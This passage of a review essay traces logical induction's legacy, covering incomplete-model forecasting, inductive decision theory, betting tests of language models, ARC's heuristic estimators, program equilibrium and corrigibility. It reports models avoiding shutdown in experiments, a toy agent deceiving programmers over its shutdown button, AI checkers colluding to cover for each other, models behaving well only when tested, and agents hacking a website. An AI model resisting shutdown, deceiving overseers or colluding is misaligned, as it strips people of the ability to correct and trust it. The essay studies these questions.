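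This answered the question that *All Mathematicians are Trollable* had left open. A program can calculate the prior to any accuracy, but the bounds may be very wide, because a long sentence has a tiny chance of being drawn. The theorem also does not guarantee that the reasoner will recognise patterns before they are proved, or learn that about a tenth of the digits of π are 7s. Logical induction is also untrollable, though not exactly Bayesian, and a comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* describes it as "still the gold standard for logical uncertainty". No method yet combines a usable prior with everything a logical inductor can learn.

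### Forecasting a world too large to model

A Bayesian forecaster usually needs its hypotheses to include the true process behind its observations. This requirement is unrealistic for an agent inside a world much larger than itself. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) applied the market construction to this problem.

Suppose a forecaster sees a sequence of bits in which every second bit copies the one before it, and the other bits follow no pattern it could learn. It should still learn the copying rule. Kosoy represents such partial knowledge by an incomplete model, which is a convex set of probability distributions over whole sequences, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. For the copying rule, the set contains every distribution under which the copies always match. Another incomplete model might contain every distribution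 that gives each of three possible sensor readings a probability of at least 10% every time. This model fits any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

Kosoy's main theorem covers any list of incomplete models, even an infinite one, where each model is a set of possible processes. For any such list, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every set on the list that contains the true process. The process can otherwise be arbitrarily complicated, and may even react to the forecasts.

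The proof works much like the one for LIA, with gamblers in place of traders. For each incomplete model, there are gamblers who profit if the model is true and the forecast disagrees with it. Since no gambler can make unlimited profit, the forecasts must come to agree with every true model on the list.

Kosoy credits the method to the 2016 paper, and the theorem shows that the method is useful well beyond logic. But the theorem is about forecasts, not actions. It gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy does not consider computing time. The forecaster also depends on a choice of how far ahead its forecasts need to be reliable.

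### From safe beliefs to good choices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, came closest to the theory of choice Soares had hoped for. They took logical induction's requirement that no efficient challenger can beat the reasoner and applied it directly to decisions, rather than attaching a decision rule to a logical inductor.

Their agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each with a finite set of options. In round t it chooses an option, makes an estimate eₜ of the reward it will get, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory never refers to the rewards the other options would have given. The challengers, called hypotheses, each recommend an option in every round and promise a reward for taking it. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than eₜ.

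The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- It does not overestimate its rewards. The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds has no limit above zero as T grows.
- It has good reason for its rejections. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must also have followed the hypothesis's recommendations in a set of test rounds. Over those tests, the total of rewards minus promises must fall without limit.

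These conditions solve the five-and-ten problem. With rewards of 0.5 and 1 again, one hypothesis always recommends the $10 and promises a reward of 1. The agent receives exactly that reward whenever it tests the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's record never falls below zero. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely many times, and from some round on must estimate a reward of 1. Since the agent can't overestimate on average, its average reward must also approach 1, so it takes the $10 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

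The algorithm that meets the conditions is an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises, but never more than its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's action and keeps the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round. Its allowances add up without limit over time, but the total paid to all hypotheses per round shrinks towards zero. Once the hypothesis that recommends the $10 has enough wealth to bid more than 0.5, it outbids one that accurately promises 0.5 for the $5, receives a reward of 1 and becomes richer. A hypothesis that promises 1 for taking the $5 loses money whenever it wins with a bid above 0.5.

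In Garrabrant's construction, a pessimistic belief about the $10 could survive because the agent never tested it. Here the agent tests an optimistic hypothesis as soon as that hypothesis has enough money to pay for the test, and pessimistic claims about other options don't affect the auction. The agent therefore doesn't need to choose at random.

The theory also covers choices that depend on unpredictable mathematics. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.6, and the other gives a reward equal to a binary digit very far along in π, which is either 0 or 1. Ordinary decision theory can only recommend calculating the digit. If an agent of this kind faces many such choices, and the digits look random to anyone with its computing power, it learns to choose the certain 0.6.

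The inductive agent can also handle a paradox that a logically omniscient agent cannot. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. If an agent knew which option it would choose, it would prefer the other one, so it cannot know its choice. The inductive agent learns to take the 0.5 nearly every time. Oesterheld and colleagues reject the common standard of minimising regret, which compares the agent's rewards with what other options would have given. No deterministic agent can meet that standard here, because whichever option it takes, the other would have given more.

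These agents need much less computation than LIA. If every hypothesis takes at most g(t) steps in round t, up to a constant factor, some agent can run in g(t) steps times a factor that can grow as slowly as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that, except in trivial cases, no such agent can run within the same limit as its hypotheses.

The guarantees hold only in the limit, though, and the agent considers only the reward in the current round. It may have to test bad advice infinitely often, which is a problem if a single test could be fatal. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but they can also settle on almost any other pattern in which each does better than it could guarantee by itself. The theory does not predict which pattern they will settle on.

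The agents generally make the choices recommended by evidential decision theory, which judges an action by the outcome one would expect on learning that one had taken it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a closed box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize. The agents therefore learn to leave the smaller prize, and they do well. But an agent that follows evidential decision theory refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, so agents still need to decide from an earlier point of view.

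Oesterheld and colleagues say that logical induction partly inspired their work. They conjecture that agents that meet their conditions could be built from logical inductors that randomise their actions, and ask whether a stronger version of the conditions would also make an agent's beliefs coherent. The method of logical induction thus contributed to a theory of choice, but the theory does not use the probabilities that logical inductors assign.

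### Approving a successor

The self-trust theorem covers a logical inductor's beliefs about its own later prices. An agent that builds or modifies a successor has to judge whether the successor will act well and compare this with what would happen if it intervened. If it never intervenes, its beliefs about intervening may be as poor as the earlier agent's beliefs about the $10.

Researchers call the general problem tiling. Demski and colleagues define a set of properties as tiling if an agent with them is not motivated to change them over time. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. In *Seeking Collaborators*, posted in late 2024, Demski mentioned Eisenstat's "limited tiling result" for a decision theory that uses logical induction, and said he hoped to improve significantly on that result. He knew of nobody else still working on tiling.

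Demski and colleagues returned to agents with an ordinary prior in their 2025 paper. Its first theorem is about a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent chooses, all at once, a policy that covers every possible observation. The theorem assumes that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification then has the same value as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

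Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying, because an agent that has settled everything in advance doesn't need to trust anyone. So they turned to an older version of the theory, in which the agent chooses a response to one observation at a time.

That version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, learns that this is its second turn and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red on the other turn, it chooses red on this one too.

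To prove that this agent won't want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assumed there were no such traps. They required that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its individual actions must also look at least as good to the agent. They criticised their own theorem because the agent trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They then looked for assumptions that would require the agent to reason more realistically about its other decisions.

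A follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, allows that any action might disrupt the agent's computation, whereas the first paper treated self-modification as a separate kind of action that always works. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, posted in January 2026, Demski called the follow-up an incremental improvement. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* points out that the 2025 theorem assumes logical omniscience and tries to replace that assumption with a condition on an inductor.

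Demski's most direct use of logical induction for this purpose began in 2026, with Anson Berns. In *What Comes With Cheap Math*, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents the improvement of AI. The question is when the first can justifiably trust the second. Demski and Berns worked largely by talking to Claude Opus 4.8 and having it verify the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Several times they found large gaps between what Claude had claimed in English and what Lean had verified. Demski had not yet read the formal theorem statements when the post appeared.

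Even if the results hold as described, they have several limitations, which Demski lists. The agents in the model take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and do not use updateless reasoning, and the model does not account for self-fulfilling prophecies. Garrabrant described much the same difficulties in 2017.

### Is logical induction at fault?

A reader of Garrabrant's post argued that the trouble with untaken actions came from the approximation. With a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will stop, an agent can solve the five-and-ten problem without forced exploration. Eisenstat agreed that ideas from proof-based agents would also fix Garrabrant's example. If the inductor gave probability 1 to everything already proved and followed the rules for "and", "or" and "not" exactly, it would use the easy proof that the $10 is worth $10.

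But Garrabrant's example was meant to represent decisions where the agent has no time to prove what its actions lead to and must generalise from experience. An agent gets no experience of actions it never takes, whichever method it uses to form its beliefs, so the failure comes from the problem itself. Oesterheld and colleagues got around it by changing what they required of the agent, so that it no longer needs beliefs about actions it doesn't take.

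Logical induction does not amount to a theory of logical counterfactuals. Garrabrant conjectured informally that the lengths of proofs could show what would follow from an action an agent does not take, but *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which this gives the wrong answer. In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein listed decision theory, logical uncertainty and trust in a successor as separate problems. They expected a theory of logical uncertainty, which logical induction later provided, to be only a first step towards understanding logical counterfactuals.

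The lack of a prior, by contrast, is a real limitation of logical induction, since updateless reasoning works well for an ordinary Bayesian agent, which has one. But adding a prior would not fully solve the problem. In *Coherent Care*, published in February 2026, Demski describes the need to supply a prior as a real drawback of updateless decision theory, and asks which mathematical truths the prior should include. An agent whose prior includes the digit of π has no reason to pay in counterlogical mugging, while an agent whose prior includes too little arithmetic cannot work out what paying would achieve.

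## Whether it matters for AI systems built by training

Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend logical inductors for practical use. They hoped the work would be useful indirectly, as they thought Solomonoff's had been. His work came before many of today's ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of several models. The researchers expected logical induction to lead to new ensemble methods too, and to clearer guarantees about how such methods behave.

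Ten years later, no method in common use appears to derive from the paper. Developers train language models to predict text and then reward them for good answers and completed tasks. Neither stage uses a market of traders or anything like the logical induction criterion. The closest practical work consists of tests that measure how much a bettor could win against a language model's probabilities, and one experimental training method that uses such a bettor.

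### Betting against language models

We can check today whether a model's forecasts about 2028 are consistent with each other, even though we can't score their accuracy until then. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) treat a model's probabilities as opening prices in a market that pays traders for improving them. A trader who moves a price from p to q gains log q − log p dollars if the claim is true, and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it is false. The model's score on a set of related claims is the largest profit a trader could guarantee, however the claims turn out.

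If a model gives probability a to a claim and b to its negation, this profit is

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

and it is zero when a and b add up to 1. A model that gives 60% to both loses about 4 cents. One that says 50% and 60% loses about 1 cent, which is where Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for failure. Errors cost more near certainty. A model that says 89% and 1% also misses the right total by ten points, but it loses almost 6 cents.

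The negation check is one of ten. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed it on 58% of questions from forecasting sites and 52% of questions written from news articles. Another check requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B). Models with less coherent conditional probabilities tended to make less accurate forecasts. The correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.92 on the first set of questions and 0.71 on the second. For the negation check the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so some checks are much better indicators of accuracy than others.

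Paleka and colleagues also tried to use the bets to improve the forecasts. They asked a model several related questions, calculated where the trader would move the prices, and used those prices as the forecasts. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably on other checks. They also did not reliably become more accurate. Coherent forecasts can be inaccurate, since a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation check perfectly.

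In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate sessions, how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. In one case, the model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to the range covering exactly those two outcomes. These probabilities can be used as prices, in dollars, for contracts that pay $1 if the return falls in the given range. A bettor who buys a third of a contract on each narrow range and sells a third of one on the wide range then gains just over a cent, whatever the stock does.

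The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied far less. GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less coherent when the prompt mentioned that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, and some irrelevant remarks increased the profit about tenfold. When Andrews and Sarkar asked the model all 14 questions about a stock at once, almost all the incoherence disappeared.

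Neither paper cites logical induction. Andrews and Sarkar start from de Finetti's theorem, and Paleka and colleagues start from a market design by the economist Robin Hanson. Some people who study such markets do know about logical induction. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), a theoretical paper, calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty.

A better explanation is that the 2016 criterion cannot serve as a test. Any finite record of prices is consistent with it, so no experiment could show that a language model meets it or fails it. De Finetti's older condition can be checked on a fixed list of claims on a single day, as long as the tester already knows how the claims are logically related. These studies use claims whose relations are easy to know, so they don't test the hard part of the original problem, which is recognising logical relations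 before anyone has proved them.

### A trader in the training process

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) cites the 2016 paper and borrows its idea of protecting a reasoner from limited traders. It limits how many claims the traders can combine in each bet, usually to two or three, rather than limiting their computing time. These traders should not be able to make a guaranteed profit above some small amount by betting against the model.

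Dragonevskiy also gives a reason to expect incoherence from models that learn by predicting text. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts some claim and half from an author who denies it, and each tends to write in a different style. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim 60% when a question is in the first style and 40% when it is in the second. A bettor can then sell a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 60 cents, buy the same bet for 40, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data would not help, because the model has correctly learned how often each style goes with the claim, and nothing in its training compares the two answers.

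In the first experiment, the typical guaranteed profit was below 5 cents per dollar against each of four small models. Dragonevskiy had announced in advance that this result would end the project. A later look at the results revealed a larger problem, which was that the models often gave the same claim different probabilities depending on whether the question was in Russian with yes-or-no answers or in English with true-or-false answers. Bets across the two formats gained an average of 15 cents per dollar against the smallest model and 6 cents against the largest, which has 7 billion parameters.

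Dragonevskiy then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reduce the sum

error on the task + λ × the trader's guaranteed profit

where λ sets how much the profit counts. Two of the first four runs collapsed. Models can escape the trader by answering 50% to everything, or by giving extreme answers that agree with one another but not with the facts. A third term, which penalised wrong probabilities for known facts, mostly prevented this. Over ten runs, the average profit from bets across formats was 4.1 cents, compared with 11.6 cents after ordinary training on the same task. Accuracy on new facts was slightly higher, at 84.8% instead of 83.2%. The third term without the trader did not reduce the profit across formats, so that improvement came from the trader.

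In another version, the trader was a small neural network that could choose among eight bets, four genuine and four that relied on false logical relations. Its only inputs were the prices and surface features such as negation words, and it learned to put about 75% of its money on the genuine bets. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to putting a logical inductor's traders into a trained system.

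The method worked less well on a 7-billion-parameter model, where one run in four collapsed. Before this training, that model was already almost certain about nearly everything, so some of its apparent coherence was dogmatism. Dragonevskiy does not claim that the method reduces factual errors in what models write. One researcher's experiments on small models only weakly support the hope of 2016, but they show that the idea can be turned into a working training method.

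### An estimator that takes arguments into account

Paul Christiano, who had reviewed logical induction for Open Philanthropy, later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that also works on uncertainty about mathematics. In 2022 its researchers considered the market approach and decided they needed something different.

They begin with the way mathematicians argue for the twin prime conjecture. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody can prove how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but with no reason to think the two events are related, the natural guess is to multiply their probabilities, which gives 1/ln² N. There should then be about N/ln² N pairs of twin primes up to N. This number grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many.

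The title of *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) refers to the step of multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent. The conclusion is open to revision. For example, the same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until someone notices that one of x and x + 1 is always even. For twin primes, all the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%.

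Christiano and colleagues want a program that can judge such arguments as mechanically as a proof checker judges proofs. They call it a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and any set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. They ask that:

- its estimates add up, so that the estimate for X + Y is the sum of the estimates for X and Y, and the estimate for a known number is that number
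- it accept proofs as arguments
- irrelevant arguments, repetition and the order of the arguments make no difference
- it treat X and Y as independent until an argument connects them

In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all these properties, even for simple electronic circuits. One of their examples is a circuit with three random input bits. Multiplying probabilities at every step gives a 30/64 chance that the output is 1, but the true chance is 16/64, because two parts of the circuit share an input. A good estimator should correct its estimate when given information about the shared input.

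A logical inductor receives theorems, not arguments. As Christiano and colleagues point out, it would not automatically change its probability for the twin prime conjecture in response to the argument above. It would give weight to arguments of this kind only after they had predicted well many times. David Corfield made a similar complaint in 2016, when he wanted an account of mathematicians' reasons for believing a conjecture. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) calls this the difference between inductive and deductive reasoning. A logical inductor gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far, whereas a heuristic estimator should reason from the problem itself.

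This difference matters for safety. ARC hopes to estimate how often a trained model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in testing. A trader that has grown rich by predicting good behaviour will keep predicting it, which is a mistake if the model behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of ARC's researchers, describes the aim as building estimators that never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

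The post gives an example about estimating an average score over the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 60 of 100 checked numbers score +1, someone who relies on samples would estimate an average of 0.2. An estimator of ARC's kind starts by assuming that the scores are unrelated and average zero, so it still estimates zero for each unchecked number. The 100 known scores add up to 20, so its estimate of the average is 20 divided by 2³⁰, which is almost exactly zero.

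In 2025 ARC set itself a more concrete goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains the goal, which is to estimate neural networks' outputs more efficiently than by running them on random inputs. ARC has since succeeded for wide networks with random weights. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates such a network's average output without running it, and does so more accurately than sampling, both in theory and in practice. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve the algorithm.

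The networks that people use have trained weights, and training adds structure that an estimator for random networks will miss. ARC's researcher writes that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find such structure and pass it on to an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC also wants a tool that detects when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but the researcher cannot yet say how it would work. Like logical induction, the programme has produced mathematics but no method for checking the models that companies release.

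### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

"Logical Induction" opens with two conjectures that mathematicians were uncertain about, the twin prime conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from the standard approximation. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

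Accounts of the discovery mention no theory of logical uncertainty. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge had Claude start with an easier version of the problem, then steered it towards a setting where he thought he could combine two ideas. Claude supplied a key step near the end. Choosing which idea to pursue takes a sense of what is probably true, which Claude presumably acquired in training, much as mathematicians acquire it through experience. The final check needed no probabilities, because the proof checker Lean either accepts a step or rejects it. A logical inductor could hardly have helped with the search, since nobody can direct its computation towards a particular question.

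It is harder to say how well models' confidence in mathematical claims matches the truth, because the three betting studies used questions about news, stock returns and everyday facts. In an anecdote from August 2026, Claude set out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and instead found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Anthropic says Claude was sceptical of the result at first, but a Lean proof later confirmed it. This single case of misplaced doubt doesn't show how often such doubts are right.

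To measure a model's calibration, someone would have to record its probabilities for many claims before anyone settles them. Recent progress in mathematics could supply the claims. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October 2026. But a single new method might settle hundreds of these claims the same way, and such clusters can make even an excellent forecaster look badly calibrated.

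Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and they were right, but people did much worse at predicting when a proof would arrive. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a panel of experienced forecasters gave a 10% probability that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

The proof is also relevant to ARC's example about prime factors. ARC's researcher assumed that the scores are unrelated when no proof of this existed, but according to the post, it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The heuristic assumption was thus a correct guide before anyone could justify it, as Christiano and colleagues would expect of a good heuristic argument.

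The proof is good evidence for the view that MIRI's theory has little bearing on real systems. A trained model helped solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, apparently without any help from a theory of uncertainty about mathematics. Dewey's doubt that the ideal would explain anything about neural networks has also held up so far. The proof counts less against MIRI's researchers, who did not expect AI to be built out of logic. They expected engineers to benefit from an ideal to approximate, and after ten years the closest anyone has come to that is Dragonevskiy's experiments. The proof least affects the argument from removing confusion. Christiano and colleagues write that formal theories of inductive reasoning may help clarify the standards for judging an estimator, even though they are not good estimators themselves.

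### Capability without a theory

Defenders of the theory can reply that capability without understanding is exactly what worries them. Williams reports that after the announcement, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Nobody understands the proof. Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Levine sees a broader danger in competition, which pushes people to delegate work to systems they do not understand, such as a trading program that outperforms human traders for reasons its makers cannot explain.

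This reply is too easy to defend if every advance counts in its favour. If Claude had used logical induction to find the proof, the theory's defenders would have called that a success as well. They need a case in which a system was unreliable for lack of a theory and this theory would have helped. The Riemann hypothesis is not such a case, because several independent programs have checked every step of the proof, so people can rely on the result without understanding the 17 million lines.

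However, a checker guarantees only the statement it was given. Levine imagines a tool that correctly proves a weaker inequality than the one the mathematician had in mind. There may be no exact statement to check for a question such as whether an AI system will behave well in a situation nobody has tested. Developers then depend on other evidence, such as the text models write while they reason. After hundreds of AI agents hacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators could read the agents' reasoning about how to do it. Levine warns that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

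The worry is therefore justified for questions that no program can check, but it is a poor argument for logical induction. A logical inductor learns as its deductive process settles claims, and it gets no such feedback about a kind of failure that has never occurred. Levine suggests a more natural use, for AI agents that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. An agent that has not yet found a proof of what the other will do could use a probability instead. That would still require an inductor fast enough to run and code simple enough to reason about, and the weights of a large neural network are too complex for that.

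## What one solved problem says about the others

Levine's suggestion about AI agents that read each other's code builds on an earlier result from MIRI's circle, about programs that search for proofs about one another. Like logical induction, that result and a later one about players who must predict each other came from researchers interested in alignment and answered most of what those researchers had asked. Other problems from the same programme have remained unsolved for more than a decade. Comparing the solved problems with the unsolved ones helps to judge whether logical induction was typical.

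### Programs that prove things about each other

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma each player does better by defecting, but this can change if the players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing. For example, a program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would then cooperate, and neither would gain by switching to a program that defects. But adding a comment to one copy's code would make both defect.

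In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues looked for a program that cooperates more widely but never with an opponent that defects. Their simplest answer was FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to need the other to commit first. They cooperate anyway, because of Löb's theorem, the same result that stops a system from proving its own proofs reliable:

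1. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If φ had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so φ would be true.
2. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning about the two programs, so it proves "if φ is provable, then φ".
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves φ. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

This works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages. But FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves that a version with a limit of k characters per proof also cooperates with itself, once k is large enough. Critch had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome, and all of them got it wrong at first.

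Nobody knows how large k has to be, and Levine listed this as an open problem in 2026. Barasz and colleagues also failed to find a useful definition of the best program. If two programs of FairBot's general type ever behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other, so no program does best against every opponent.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used Lean to check the version of the theory that limits proof lengths. They also settled a match that Critch and others had listed as an open problem in 2022. In it, a FairBot with limit k plays a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof, within the same limit, that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and any proof into another of the same length, so the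 two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

The outcomes of some matches are still unknown because one program needs a short proof that the other's search for a proof will fail, and logicians don't know whether such short proofs exist.

The mathematics is the same whether cooperation helps people or harms them. Barasz and colleagues wanted programs to cooperate, but Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation mainly as a danger. Developers may have AI systems check each other's work, and systems that cooperate could cover for each other instead. In simulations with eight programs, cooperation mostly rose as the programs learned more about their opponents.

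### Players who must predict each other

Economists posed the other problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem and always choose what seems best. They showed that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, if each player's initial beliefs give some probability to what the others will actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth.

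This condition is hard to meet, because a player's best reply to the strategies on a list is usually not on the list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some fixed round, or until somebody defects, and to defect from then on. The best reply is a strategy of the same kind, so the beliefs are consistent. If the list also includes "copy the opponent's last move", the best reply is no longer on it.

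Leike and colleagues solved the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that MIRI researchers had described in 2015. Given a program and a number p, the oracle reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability above p. The program may also use the oracle to check whether it is itself more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the opposite. The oracle avoids this paradox because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. For this program it answers by a fair coin toss, so the program outputs 1 half the time and neither answer is wrong. Logical inductors handle the sentence about their own price in much the same way, by pricing it very close to 50 cents.

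The class of strategies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle includes every ordinary computable strategy, as well as the best replies to beliefs about the whole class. No program can compute a reflective oracle, but for some reflective oracles, a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers.

Reaching equilibrium is harder when the players don't know what game they are playing. Suppose one player wins when two coins match and the other wins when they differ. The first repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, the second always plays heads, and the first wins two thirds of the time. The second could easily do better, but neither player will change strategy if both believe that doing so would mean never winning again. The same thing happened to the agent that never took the $10. Leike and colleagues showed that players get close to equilibrium if they regularly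 pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and act on it for a while.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the 2016 paper neither correctly stated nor fully proved an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their paper, whose co-authors include Leike and Taylor, supplies the proof. The proof still assumes that all players consult the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also uses reflective oracles, along with a new variant called a reflective universal inductor, in a theory of agents that learn alongside one another.

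### An agent that accepts correction

Corrigibility has gone differently. An AI system is corrigible if it lets its makers correct it or turn it off, without resisting or deceiving them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted to give it a goal that meets five conditions:

- It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
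- It has no incentive to prevent this.
- It has no incentive to cause it.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Rewarding an agent for shutting down when somebody presses a button is the obvious approach, but it can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the agent can achieve 10 units of value if nobody presses it, and the chance of a press is 50%. By misleading its programmers, the agent can cut that chance to 10%, but the effort reduces the 10 units to 9. If shutting down is worth c, honesty is worth 5 + 0.5c on average and deception is worth 8.1 + 0.1c, so the agent deceives whenever c is below 7.75. If it can also raise the chance of a press to 90% with the same loss of value, it will do so whenever c is above 10.25. It might cause harm on purpose to frighten people into turning it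 off.

If the agent gives up nothing by influencing people, only a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives. The agent is then indifferent to the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues also rejected adding penalties for deception, because the agent would still gain by finding a way to mislead people that the definition of deception missed. They left the problem "wide-open".

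Several later papers propose solutions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for modifying any goal so that it meets four of the conditions, and extends the method to cover the condition about building other agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five goals in strict order of priority. Deference to people comes first and the task comes last, so no amount of success at the task can make up for less deference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that a two-level ranking can express the shutdown conditions.

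A strict ranking removes the need to find the right value of c, but someone still has to define "deference" and "truthfulness" as quantities a machine can measure. *Core Safety Values* leaves this to machine learning. Because these measures rank above the task, any errors in them will also take priority over it.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that existing solutions to the problem reduce performance too much, and that the case for needing them is weaker than it looks. One argument that the problem is hard is a theorem by Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better if it keeps running will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad points out that some natural solutions reject one of these assumptions, that the agent cares only about the outcome and not about whether it tampered with the button. He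 also compares the agent to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked.

Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When instructed to allow it, the OpenAI models avoided it 2% of the time or less, but Grok 4 still did so 72% of the time. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting when they were told exactly how to comply. These results suggest that clear instructions can change this behaviour without a theory of corrigibility, but they show little about a catastrophe because they come from 2025 models doing a harmless task.

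As of 2026, researchers can meet most or all of the 2015 conditions in theory, but they have not agreed that these are the right conditions. Unlike the logical induction criterion, the recent proposals were designed specifically to meet those conditions, so their success mainly shows that the conditions are compatible.

### Human concepts in a machine's model

In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein also asked how to find a human concept in a machine's learned model of the world. In their example, programmers want a system to make diamonds and define diamond by how carbon atoms bond. If the system later replaces its model of atoms with one of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find anything that matches the definition.

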